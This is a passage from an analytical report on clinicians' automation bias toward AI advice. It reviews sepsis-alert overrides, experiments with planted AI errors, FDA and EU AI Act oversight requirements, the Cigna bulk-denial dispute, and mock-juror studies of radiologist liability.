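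A count of overrides can't show how often clinicians exercise independent judgment, because the hospital's records would show the same dismissal whatever the reason for it. Owoyemi and colleagues interviewed five doctors and five nurses in Chicago about why they dismissed Epic's sepsis alerts. Some did so because the alert conflicted with their own assessment, which is independent judgment. Others did so because the team was already evaluating the patient for sepsis, so the alert was right but useless. Clinicians also dismissed alerts that interrupted urgent care or concerned a patient who was not theirs, and in those cases they may not have judged the alert at all.

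Treating unacknowledged alerts as ignored can also be an error, because a clinician can judge an alert without acknowledging it. A doctor may see the warning, remember that a raised heart rate is expected after the patient's recent surgery, and carry on. The 87% of alerts that went unacknowledged at Yale probably include some that clinicians judged this way and some that nobody read.

Many of the ignored alerts were probably not worth acting on. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) covered two emergency departments in Houston, where 2,253 patients had both sepsis and an alert. For half of them, the alert came after the sepsis had begun. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* rarely found sepsis alerts accurate or informative. Clinicians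 who have learned this from experience can reasonably expect the next alert to be useless, but that expectation may also lead them to dismiss the rare alert that is right.

A hospital could separate these groups by asking clinicians to pick a reason for each dismissal from a short list, such as "already treating" or "findings don't fit". But a busy clinician may pick whichever reason is quickest, and the extra click adds to the burden that causes fatigue. The hospital would probably get better answers, from far fewer clinicians, by sampling dismissed alerts and talking briefly with the clinicians the same day.

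### The second version of Epic's model

Epic released a redesigned sepsis model in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, or from 0.80 to 0.90 using only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Its correct warnings came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the health system.

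The new version therefore seems to detect something that clinicians have not yet acted on, so its alerts can give them independent information. Findings about the first version should not be used as evidence about the second, although more than 100 organisations were still running the first in August 2025.

Clinicians' orders may still have inflated these results. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, and clinicians could see the alerts. If an alert prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient with failing organs, the patient meets the definition and the alert counts as correct. The researchers note that the number of sepsis cases did not change after the new model was introduced. That is reassuring but not conclusive, because the old model had already been issuing alerts at all four systems, and those alerts could have prompted such orders too.

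Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) provide stronger reassurance in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. They studied three hospitals near Boston where the model ran silently, so its scores could not have influenced anyone's orders. The model's AUC was still 0.86 when they used one score per stay.

Each stay produces many scores, though, and clinicians have to respond to alerts as they come. When Tuttle and colleagues assessed every prediction separately, the AUC fell to 0.62, and only 4% of the alerts came within eight hours before the onset of sepsis. That is 24 false alerts for every true one. (The model had not been tuned to these hospitals, as it had in the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied.)

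At that rate, a clinician who dismissed every alert unread would be right 96% of the time. A hospital that found 96% of sampled dismissals justified might conclude that its staff were judging the alerts well, but staff who had stopped reading them could produce the same result. The hospital would also need to know how often staff confirmed true alerts.

### Treatment advice that physicians adapt

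Clinicians either confirm or dismiss an alert, but most decisions about sepsis have more than two possible answers. Patients with sepsis often have dangerously low blood pressure, which doctors can treat with intravenous fluids, drugs called vasopressors that tighten the blood vessels, or both. *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* (Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues, 2026) explains that excess fluid can collect in the lungs, vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm, and guidelines don't settle the best combination for every patient.

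In October 2026, some of the same researchers published an experiment, *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. They gave each of 228 American critical care physicians four to six written cases, all based on real patients and chosen for their complexity. For each case, the physician chose a treatment for the next four hours from 14 to 16 options. Five sepsis specialists had rated every option without seeing the AI's advice, and the options with the top rating counted as optimal.

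The researchers randomly assigned each physician to receive one of three kinds of advice, and withheld it on one randomly chosen case to measure unaided decisions. The last column of the table gives the estimated result if the physicians had always followed the AI's advice.

| Advice | Optimal decisions | Optimal if always followed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
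| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation made optimal decisions far more often than the AI, whose recommendations were optimal about 32% of the time. This rules out nominal review for the group as a whole, because physicians who approved every recommendation would have matched the AI's rate. The single-recommendation group also appears to have done better than unaided physicians, but the nine-point difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Its advantage over the "options to avoid" group was significant.

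The 31.8% depends heavily on the choice of cases because there were only six. A better recommendation in one of them could have raised the figure by about 17 percentage points. In records of 6,928 real patients, the same AI's recommendations had been associated with better outcomes than the treatments doctors gave, though not in the complex cases.

### What a count of overrides leaves out

Each of the twelve basic treatments combines one of four fluid options with one of three vasopressor options. Sivaraman and colleagues call a plan "adjacent" if it matches the AI's recommendation on one of these and differs by a single step on the other. They call choosing an adjacent plan in response to the AI "advice adaptation."

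Suppose a physician intends to give more than a litre of fluid and no vasopressor, and the AI recommends up to a litre of fluid and one vasopressor. The physician reconsiders and reduces the fluid to less than a litre, but still gives no vasopressor. The AI changed the treatment, but a hospital that records only acceptances and overrides would count an override because the final plan differs from the recommendation. It would also count an override if the physician had never looked at the AI's advice and had kept the original plan.

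The next table shows how common each kind of plan was. The last row is what remains after the other two.

| Plan chosen | Unaided | With one recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended treatment | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| An adjacent plan | 33.3% | 33.2% |
| Any other plan | 58.7% | 40.0% |

The share of plans at or next to the AI's recommendation rose from 41% to 60%, so the AI had more influence than an override rate of 73% might suggest to an auditor. The middle row shows that adjacent plans were equally common with and without the advice, but this average combines two opposite changes, so it does not show that nobody adapted the advice. The share of adjacent plans fell from 48.7% to 21.3% when the recommendation was good and rose from 25.5% to 38.8% when it was poor. The rise was not significant on its own, but the difference between the two changes was.

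Sivaraman and colleagues conclude that physicians adjusted their plans selectively, according to the quality of the advice. But the same figures could arise even if no physician recognised which advice was poor. Without AI, physicians were already close to the good recommendations and further from the poor ones. If everyone had moved one step towards the AI, those next to a good recommendation would have ended on it, which reduces the adjacent share. Those two steps from a poor recommendation would have ended next to it, which raises the adjacent share.

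The top row of the table gives some support to this explanation. Physicians moved to the exact recommendation about as readily when it was poor as when it was good. If they had recognised poor advice, they would probably have accepted it less often.

Moving partway toward the AI's recommendation also happened to work well in these cases, because when the recommendation was poor, adjacent plans were much more likely to be optimal than plans further away. The same small step would have made the decision worse if the best treatment had been in the opposite direction from the AI's advice. The experiment therefore shows that partly accepting poor advice can still lead to a good decision, but six cases are too few to show how often it does.

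Researchers would need each physician's first plan for the same case to distinguish the two explanations, and the experiment did not record it. They could then measure how far the physician moved on fluids and on vasopressors separately, much as the weight of advice does for a single number, and test whether physicians moved further towards good advice than towards poor advice when both were equally far from the first plan.

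The physicians' comments offer a little evidence of real reconsideration. Seven of the 158 who left comments wrote that the AI had made them think harder about the patient, and five of the seven had seen a single recommendation. One of them "felt like someone else was watching over me judging my decision". For *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, 25 physicians thought aloud while using several versions of the AI. Thinking aloud lets a researcher hear whether physicians change a plan because of the patient's condition or only because of the advice. The method is too slow for routine use, and people may reason more carefully when they have to explain themselves.

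The other two kinds of advice were meant to leave physicians more room to think, but they produced clearer signs of over-reliance. Physicians who saw options to consider chose one of them in 38.5% of decisions, compared with 15.6% unaided, and were no more selective when the options were poor. Those who saw options to avoid steered away even from good treatments that the AI had wrongly warned against, choosing them in 4.1% of decisions instead of 15.5%. An override count would miss this influence too, because a physician who avoids a good treatment on the AI's advice still appears to have chosen freely among the others.

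## Written cases with wrong AI advice: whether training, explanations or feedback help

Researchers can also use written cases like those in the sepsis treatment experiment to test remedies for over-reliance. They can plant errors in the AI's answers and compare physicians who receive help, such as training or explanations of the answers, with physicians who do not.

### Physicians with 20 hours of AI training

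Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial in Pakistan between June and August 2025, described in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to question them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o on each one. Half the physicians received recommendations without errors, while the other half received a set in which the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

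Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from marked the answers against a rubric that covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. A participant who put the wrong disease first could still earn marks for listing the right one and proposing a sensible test.

The group given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and the group given recommendations with planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points. When only the first-choice diagnosis counted, the figures were 90.5% and 76.1%.

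If these averages cover all six cases, they understate the effect of each planted error, because half the recommendations in the second group were sound. If the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the whole gap in first-choice diagnoses comes from the other three, where accuracy must have fallen by about 29 points, from 90.5% to 62%. Physicians who copied every recommendation would have got those three wrong and averaged about 45% over all six, provided each planted error changed the leading diagnosis. The group averaged well above that, so most of its members did not copy everything. But the same average would result if a third of the physicians always copied and the rest were never misled.

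Participants could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% in both groups did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. If the planted errors had no effect on the other 30%, the fall among those who consulted it was about 41 points.

That fall includes both the harm from wrong advice and the missed benefit of correct advice, because the comparison group had correct advice on the same cases. The trial, like the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, had no unaided baseline to separate the two effects. For example, if unaided physicians would have diagnosed 75% of the altered cases correctly, correct advice added about 15 points and wrong advice took away about 13.

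The trial also can't show how much the training helped, because every participant had it. Untrained physicians might have lost 60 points on the altered cases, which would mean the course roughly halved the loss, or they might have lost the same 29. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes this point and concludes only that training did not prevent the effect in this group. A second trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, enrolled 60 physicians, all of whom had also had AI training.

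To measure the benefit, researchers would have to assign physicians at random to training or no training, and then give each group both correct and wrong advice. The correct advice matters because a course could make physicians more suspicious of all advice, which would be harmful where the AI is good. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an American trial in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why physicians gained so little, but one explanation the trial's researchers offered is that physicians dismissed correct suggestions.

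### Explanations and citations

An explanation could help a clinician catch an error if it showed that the AI had reached its answer for a bad reason. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. The clinicians read cases of acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. They assessed two cases without AI, three with a standard model's predictions and three with predictions that the researchers had systematically biased. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model.

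Accuracy without AI was 73%. The table shows the change from that baseline in percentage points.

| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The study included an unaided baseline, so the 11.3-point loss can be attributed to the wrong advice, an effect the Pakistani trial could not isolate. With explanations, the loss was only about two points smaller, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

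The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that the explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A clinician who understood the highlighting had good reason to discard a pneumonia prediction based on the patient's bones. The clinicians may not have studied the highlighted areas, or may not have realised what they implied about the prediction. The experiment does not distinguish between these two problems. A clearer display might solve the first, and training the second.

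Language models produce written explanations, which are easier to follow than a highlighted image but can be persuasive even when they are wrong. *AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for AI second opinions, cites an experiment by Umerenkov and colleagues in which written explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although a fair number of the explanations contained errors.

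Citations seem to have a similar effect. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions alone and then with a language model's answer and its sources. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They also rated whether each cited source supported the answer. The table shows how often physicians switched to the model's answer when they had been wrong and the model was right, and how often they switched when they had been right and the model was wrong. These rates are based on the study's figures for relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

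| Model's answer | Adopted when correct | Adopted when wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No source rated as supporting it | 34% | 8% | 1.0 |
| At least one source rated as supporting it | 77% | 65% | 0.4 |

When the advice came with a supporting source, physicians were much more willing to change their minds but worse at telling right advice from wrong. They gained 43 points on correct advice and lost 57 on wrong advice, so their answers would still improve overall if the model was right in more than about 57% of the disagreements.

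The researchers did not assign supporting sources at random, so the cause is uncertain. Physicians who already found the model's answer convincing may have been more inclined to rate its source as supportive. Wrong answers that come with a relevant source may also be more plausible to begin with.

Other experiments are more favourable to explanations. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes one in which experienced primary care physicians kept their accuracy when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing rationale, while medical students deferred to wrong advice more. Xu, one of the researchers, suggests that experts can check an explanation against what they already know. That fits the melanoma experiments only loosely, since explanations there did not help clinicians recognise the AI's errors.

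*LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that radiologists diagnosed cases more accurately when GPT-4 set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave a single diagnosis with little or no reasoning, or a list of five diagnoses. The researchers kept GPT-4's errors so that the advice was realistic. Step-by-step reasoning may have raised overall accuracy by leading radiologists to accept more of the correct advice, without leading them to reject more of the errors.

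### Seeing what happened to the patients

Doctors might learn to distrust a faulty AI by watching how their patients fare. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested this in two online experiments with 223 people who said they were physicians. Each participant treated 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as barely sensitive. For each patient, the participant decided whether to give the drug and then immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

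The AI's labels were unrelated to whether the drug worked. In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, the drug had no effect, and 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, participants rated the drug's effectiveness for each type of patient from 0 to 100. The researchers defined the correct rating as the difference between the recovery rates with and without the drug.

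| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled barely sensitive | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment: patients treated | 89% | 56% | |
| First experiment: effectiveness rating | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Second experiment: patients treated | 78% | 37% | |
| Second experiment: effectiveness rating | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

Participants gave the drug more often to patients with the favourable label and still believed in the label after 60 outcomes that contradicted it. They also rated a useless drug almost as highly as a useful one. Treated patients recovered 70% of the time in both experiments, so participants seem to have judged the drug by how treated patients did and paid little attention to untreated ones.

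Following the labels also changed the evidence participants saw. In the first experiment, they treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive, which left too few untreated to show what happens without the drug. Because the drug worked and more of this group received it, about 65% of them recovered, compared with 48% of the other group. A doctor who compared only these recovery rates would have thought the AI was right.

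That cannot be the whole explanation, because in the second experiment both groups recovered equally often and the gap between the ratings was slightly larger. In the first experiment, the researchers also asked participants about their views of AI. Neither their general attitudes nor how reliable they thought this AI was significantly affected how often they gave the drug.

The experiments are a harsh test of judgment in one respect, because participants knew nothing about the disease, the drug or the AI's record. The label was the only information they had before the first patient. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to it could be reasonable at the start. The final ratings are harder to defend. The experiments also had no group without labels and no group with labels from a human, so the results show the influence of a classification, not of AI in particular. The same researchers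 had found a similar pattern among lay people.

Doctors did adjust to an AI's quality in the skin disease experiment by Groh and colleagues, who revealed the correct diagnosis after every image, so doctors could see whether the AI had been right. In ordinary practice, most of the feedback doctors get is how the patient fares, which is weaker evidence because a patient may recover after the wrong treatment or die after the right one. A hospital that wants its clinicians to learn an AI's weaknesses would probably do better to send them the biopsy results or final diagnoses for cases where they and the AI disagreed.

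### Working against the clock

In most experiments, clinicians can take as long as they like, which few can do at work. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Two weeks later, they estimated again with a working AI's prediction on the screen. In each round, a ten-second countdown ran for half the images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the share of tumour cells needed for direct DNA sequencing.

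In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI (7%), an expert who had been right alone was wrong after seeing a wrong prediction. Nineteen of these cases occurred with the countdown and 19 without it, but this is weak evidence that time pressure has no effect on how often such errors occur. The countdown did seem to make the errors larger, as the experts' estimates missed the true percentage by an average of 27.8 points with it and 19.4 without it. However, with only 19 widely scattered errors in each condition, a gap of that size would arise by chance roughly one time in five.

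The experts also made 29 changes from wrong to right after a correct prediction. Following the AI across the 25% line therefore did slightly more harm than good. But a laboratory that tracked only the average error would have recorded a clear improvement, because the AI brought the average estimate closer to the truth.

The 7% is a share of all estimates, including the many for which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists adopted a wrong AI answer to harmful effect in 12 of 5,264 assisted readings, or 0.2%, about a thirtieth of that rate. But the AI was wrong in only 120 of the 5,264 readings, so the harm occurred in 10% of the readings where it was possible. If the AI in the tumour-cell experiment was on the wrong side of the line for five of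 the 20 images, the matching figure there is 38 out of 140, or 27%, which is less than three times as high.

Some of the 38 reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert who estimates 27% one day could easily estimate 23% two weeks later, and the study had no second unaided round to measure how often that happens.

The same problem affects the finding that experts gave the AI more weight under time pressure (0.54 against 0.48, where 1 means full adoption). The measure reflects how far an estimate moved but not the direction. An expert who first says 30%, sees a prediction of 50% and then says 20% has moved away from the AI but still scores 0.25. If the countdown only made estimates more erratic, the score would probably still have risen. Rosbach and colleagues also point out that pressure in a real laboratory comes from a backlog of cases rather than an on-screen clock.

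### Advice labelled as human or AI

If clinicians deferred to AI because they thought it especially reliable, they should defer less when the same advice is labelled as human. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short history and a suggested diagnosis. For each participant, two of the eight suggestions were wrong. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

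The label made no significant difference to accuracy. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points among radiologists and 38 among the other physicians, whichever label it carried. As in the Pakistani trial, the comparison is with correct advice. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but this had no visible effect on their diagnoses.

Gaube and colleagues also grouped participants by how they handled the two cases with wrong advice. Among radiologists, 28% got both right and 28% got both wrong. The researchers call the second group susceptible, which suggests a lasting trait, but two cases are too few to identify one. The radiologists were right on about half of these cases. If each had the same 50% chance on every case, a quarter would get both right and a quarter both wrong, which is close to the observed 28%. A hospital that tried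 to identify over-reliant radiologists with two planted errors each would therefore be choosing largely by luck.

*Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) summarises a randomised study of internal medicine faculty with a similar result. The physicians rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as a specialist's, and they adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed the source was AI or a specialist. The label evidently had little influence, but similar adoption rates do not show whether the physicians judged the advice.

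The British mammogram readers are an exception, since they were more sceptical of an AI's first opinion than of a colleague's. But they were responding to real opinions from each source, and an AI and a colleague make different kinds of mistakes, whereas both labelling studies changed only the name on the advice. The labelling studies suggest that much of what researchers call automation bias is a general readiness to accept a second opinion, and that warnings only about AI would not affect most of it.

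### Recording a first diagnosis, or withholding some of the advice

The simplest remedy to build into software is to require a diagnosis before showing the AI's answer. This did not protect general practitioners from wrong advice in the pilot study *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*. They diagnosed skin lesions and chose a management plan, then saw fictitious AI advice and could revise both. When the advice was wrong, correct diagnoses fell by 24 percentage points and correct plans by 29. Because the doctors had already given their own answers, the fall is direct evidence that they abandoned correct ones. On everyday cases with correct advice, the share of correct diagnoses rose from 73.6% to 86.8%.

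The mammography experiment in Milan also found that reading first gave little protection, whereas the veterinary radiologists who read first hardly changed their minds. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues that tested both orders in general diagnosis. Physicians did better with the AI than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but neither order was clearly better than the AI alone. A hospital may still want clinicians to diagnose first because this creates a record of their initial judgment, but it can't count on this to prevent deference.

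Gaube and colleagues suggest showing advice only when a physician asks for it. The physicians in Pakistan had that choice, and the planted errors still lowered their scores. The study had no comparison group that saw the recommendations automatically, so we can't tell whether the choice reduced the errors' effect. In the sepsis experiment, softer forms of advice, such as a list of options to consider, also did not make physicians more selective.

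The AI could also give no answer on some cases, ideally those it is likely to get wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice but led clinicians to miss more of the conditions that patients had. They may have taken the lack of an answer as a sign that nothing was wrong, as some mammogram readers seem to have done with unmarked images. Tests of this approach should count missed diagnoses separately.

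Software can also show how confident it is in its answer. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* covers a study of chest images in which readers worked with two AI setups, one right 76% of the time and the other 27%. Both the AI's confidence and the reader's expertise affected how well they worked together. Displayed confidence can only help if it is lower when the AI is wrong and clinicians pay attention to it, but in the first melanoma experiment, clinicians trusted the AI equally whether it reported strong or weak evidence.

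A hospital might instead ask clinicians how sure they are after seeing the advice, and send the doubtful cases to a colleague. In the chest X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, physicians were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones, so this would have caught some errors. The general practitioners, however, became more confident after seeing advice, and even wrong advice raised their confidence by 5.7 points. The cases where wrong advice convinced them most would therefore have been the least likely to reach a colleague.

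## What law asks of the reviewing clinician, and what liability rewards

A hospital that makes clinicians record a first diagnosis goes further than the main American and European rules on AI advice, which mostly concern whether clinicians are able to review it. A clinician who is able to review the advice may never do so, and a rule requiring actual review would be hard to enforce without evidence that the review took place.

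### Independent review in US law

Since 2016, US law has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a medical device, which frees its makers from the FDA's device rules. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals from devices such as heart monitors. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline, and it must support a health professional's decision. Its maker must also intend it to let the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software.

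The review condition concerns whether doctors can review the software's recommendations. The FDA recommends that makers state whom the software is for, what data it needs, how they developed and tested it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. A doctor who ignores all of this does not breach the condition, because it applies to the software and its maker's intention. The maker also doesn't have to collect evidence that doctors review anything. The guidance says only that makers may need usability testing in some cases.

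Most of the software in the experiments described so far could not qualify anyway. Products that read mammograms, chest X-rays or photographs of skin lesions analyse images, so they remain devices however easily a doctor can check them. Sepsis alerts would probably fail too, because the FDA thinks a professional making an urgent decision is unlikely to have time for independent review. According to the law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the agency has still not defined which decisions are time-critical. The independent-review condition matters most for software that suggests diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values, much like the advice in the written cases.

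The FDA's position on urgent decisions rests on automation bias, which the agency expects to increase when users have no time to consider other information. This is plausible, but the pathology experiment with a countdown supported it only weakly.

The experiments also cast doubt on whether showing clinicians the basis for a recommendation leads them to review it independently. Explanations barely reduced the harm from a biased model, and physicians accepted wrong answers more often when a cited source seemed to support the answer.

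The FDA also considers a list of options better support for a professional's judgment than a single directive, although it does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate. In the sepsis treatment experiment, however, lists produced clearer signs of over-reliance.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the text as of July 2026. The people assigned to oversee a system must be "enabled" to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically.

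These are also capacities, so a radiologist who has full authority to override the software and has attended a course on automation bias could approve every result unread, and the provider would not have breached Article 14. The Act's high-risk rules also cover logging, but a log of outputs and clicks would not show whether the radiologist had judged the case.

*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis from 2025, criticises the focus on providers because automation bias also arises from the context in which people use a system. A hospital, for example, decides how many scans a radiologist must read per hour. The analysis also questions how anyone could enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias. Awareness may be a weak remedy anyway, since planted errors still misled the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial.

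One paragraph of Article 14 does require people to review the AI's output. When an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as an image of a face, the organisation using the system may not act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration and border control. The rule resembles the independent double reading of mammograms in Germany, but it does not apply to medical devices.

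The rest of Article 14 does not apply to them yet either. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that most diagnostic AI will count as high-risk because EU medical device law requires an outside body to assess it. But a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules for such products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the new date. The delay reflects a lack of technical standards that companies could use to show compliance. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by then.

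Article 14 of the AI Act may never apply in full to diagnostic AI. In December 2025 the Commission proposed making medical device law the main framework for these products and applying the AI Act only to a limited extent. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform of medical device law on 3 December 2026. The same day, TÜV-Verband, a German association of testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients.

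### Claims that Cigna's doctors denied in bulk

Some American health insurance rules do require review. The best-known dispute about them concerned payment for care, not diagnosis, and involved a fairly simple matching program. It is still useful here because the allegation was that doctors had signed decisions without judging them.

Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on a system called PXDX at Cigna, one of the largest US insurers. The system checked each claim against a list of the tests and procedures Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. When a claim did not match the list, a company doctor could sign the denial in a batch with others, without opening the patient's file. According to internal records, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over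 two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

The doctors worked in batches, so the 1.2-second average is not the time they spent looking at each claim. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 denials in ten seconds. But the totals left little time for individual review. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months. Reviewing each for one minute would have taken about 2,000 hours, or a full working year.

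Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. It said it built the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that reviews happened after treatment, so no patient was refused care. Alan Muney, the former executive whose team developed the system, told ProPublica that no doctor or nurse reviewed these claims, but defended the system as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to deny.

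Speed alone does not show that the denials were wrong. If the list was accurate, a doctor who opened every file might have upheld most of the denials. ProPublica describes a $350 vitamin D test that two Cigna doctors refused to cover, one after the other. An outside reviewer later found the test medically necessary, but one case is not enough to estimate an error rate.

Appeals are a poor substitute, because Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. A follow-up ProPublica article cites a congressional committee chair's figure that about 80% of appealed denials in Cigna's Medicare Advantage plans were overturned. But those denials were for requests for approval before treatment, and patients with strong cases are presumably more likely to appeal. A more direct test of whether review was nominal would be how often medical directors refused to sign denials the system had proposed,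 but ProPublica gives no figure for this.

Maryland's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would find it difficult to comply with state law. The Hospitalist reported that Cigna members then sued in federal court in California, alleging the company had failed to carry out the "thorough, fair, and objective" review that state rules require. In March 2025 the court dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed.

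California has also adopted a more explicit rule, Senate Bill 1120, which since January 2025 has allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to decide that care is not medically necessary. That person must consider the patient's clinical history and individual circumstances.

| Provision | Who must comply | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| US condition for decision-support software | Makers that want the exemption | Capacity to review |
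| AI Act, Article 14, general rule | Makers of high-risk AI | Capacity to review and override |
| AI Act, Article 14, biometric identification | Organisations that use the system | Review by two people |
| California Senate Bill 1120 | Health insurers | Review by a qualified health professional |

None of the four provisions specifies what evidence would show that a person had judged the case. A signature would not be enough, since Cigna's denial letters were signed.

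### How mock jurors judge a missed finding

A clinician who misses a disease may have to defend the decision in court, so jurors' views of AI could influence how clinicians use it. Because there are few legal precedents, researchers have turned to mock juries. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* summarises one such experiment, published in *NEJM AI* in May 2025 by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues. They asked 1,334 US adults to read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer, seriously harming the patient, and to decide whether the radiologist was liable. Each participant read one of five versions, chosen at random, which differed in whether an AI had also examined the scan, what it had found and whether participants learned its error rate.

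The table gives the results for the brain bleed. The 72.9% comes from Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (2026), the one-third from Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), and the other two figures from *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a page by AZmed, which sells radiology AI.

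| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| It also missed the bleed | 50.0% |
| It also missed the bleed, with the share of its negative results that are wrong | About one-third |
| It flagged the bleed | 72.9% |
| It flagged the bleed, with the information that half its flags are false alarms | 48.8% |

For the missed lung cancer, 63.5% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had also missed it, and 78.7% did when the AI had flagged it. An AI that made the same mistake did not protect the radiologist. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, participants were equally likely to side with the radiologist when the AI had also missed the cancer and when no AI was used.

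Some of the extra blame is reasonable. A correct flag is evidence that the abnormality was visible, and a radiologist who dismisses a warning has had a chance to look again. But participants knew that the AI had been right, while the radiologist had to decide without knowing whether the flag was a false alarm.

The effect of the error rate is harder to justify. If half of an AI's flags are false alarms, the other half are real bleeds, which is a strong reason to take each flag seriously. Participants may have read the 50% figure as a sign that the AI was unreliable. They had better grounds for leniency when the AI had also missed the bleed, because if its negative results are rarely wrong, a bleed it missed was probably hard to see.

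### When agreement is the safer choice

A radiologist who knows about these verdicts has a reason to accept a flag they believe is false, because rejecting it could mean losing a lawsuit, while accepting it usually means another scan. Bernstein told Bettelheim that one concern is this kind of defensive medicine, in which doctors order extra tests that raise costs and make patients anxious.

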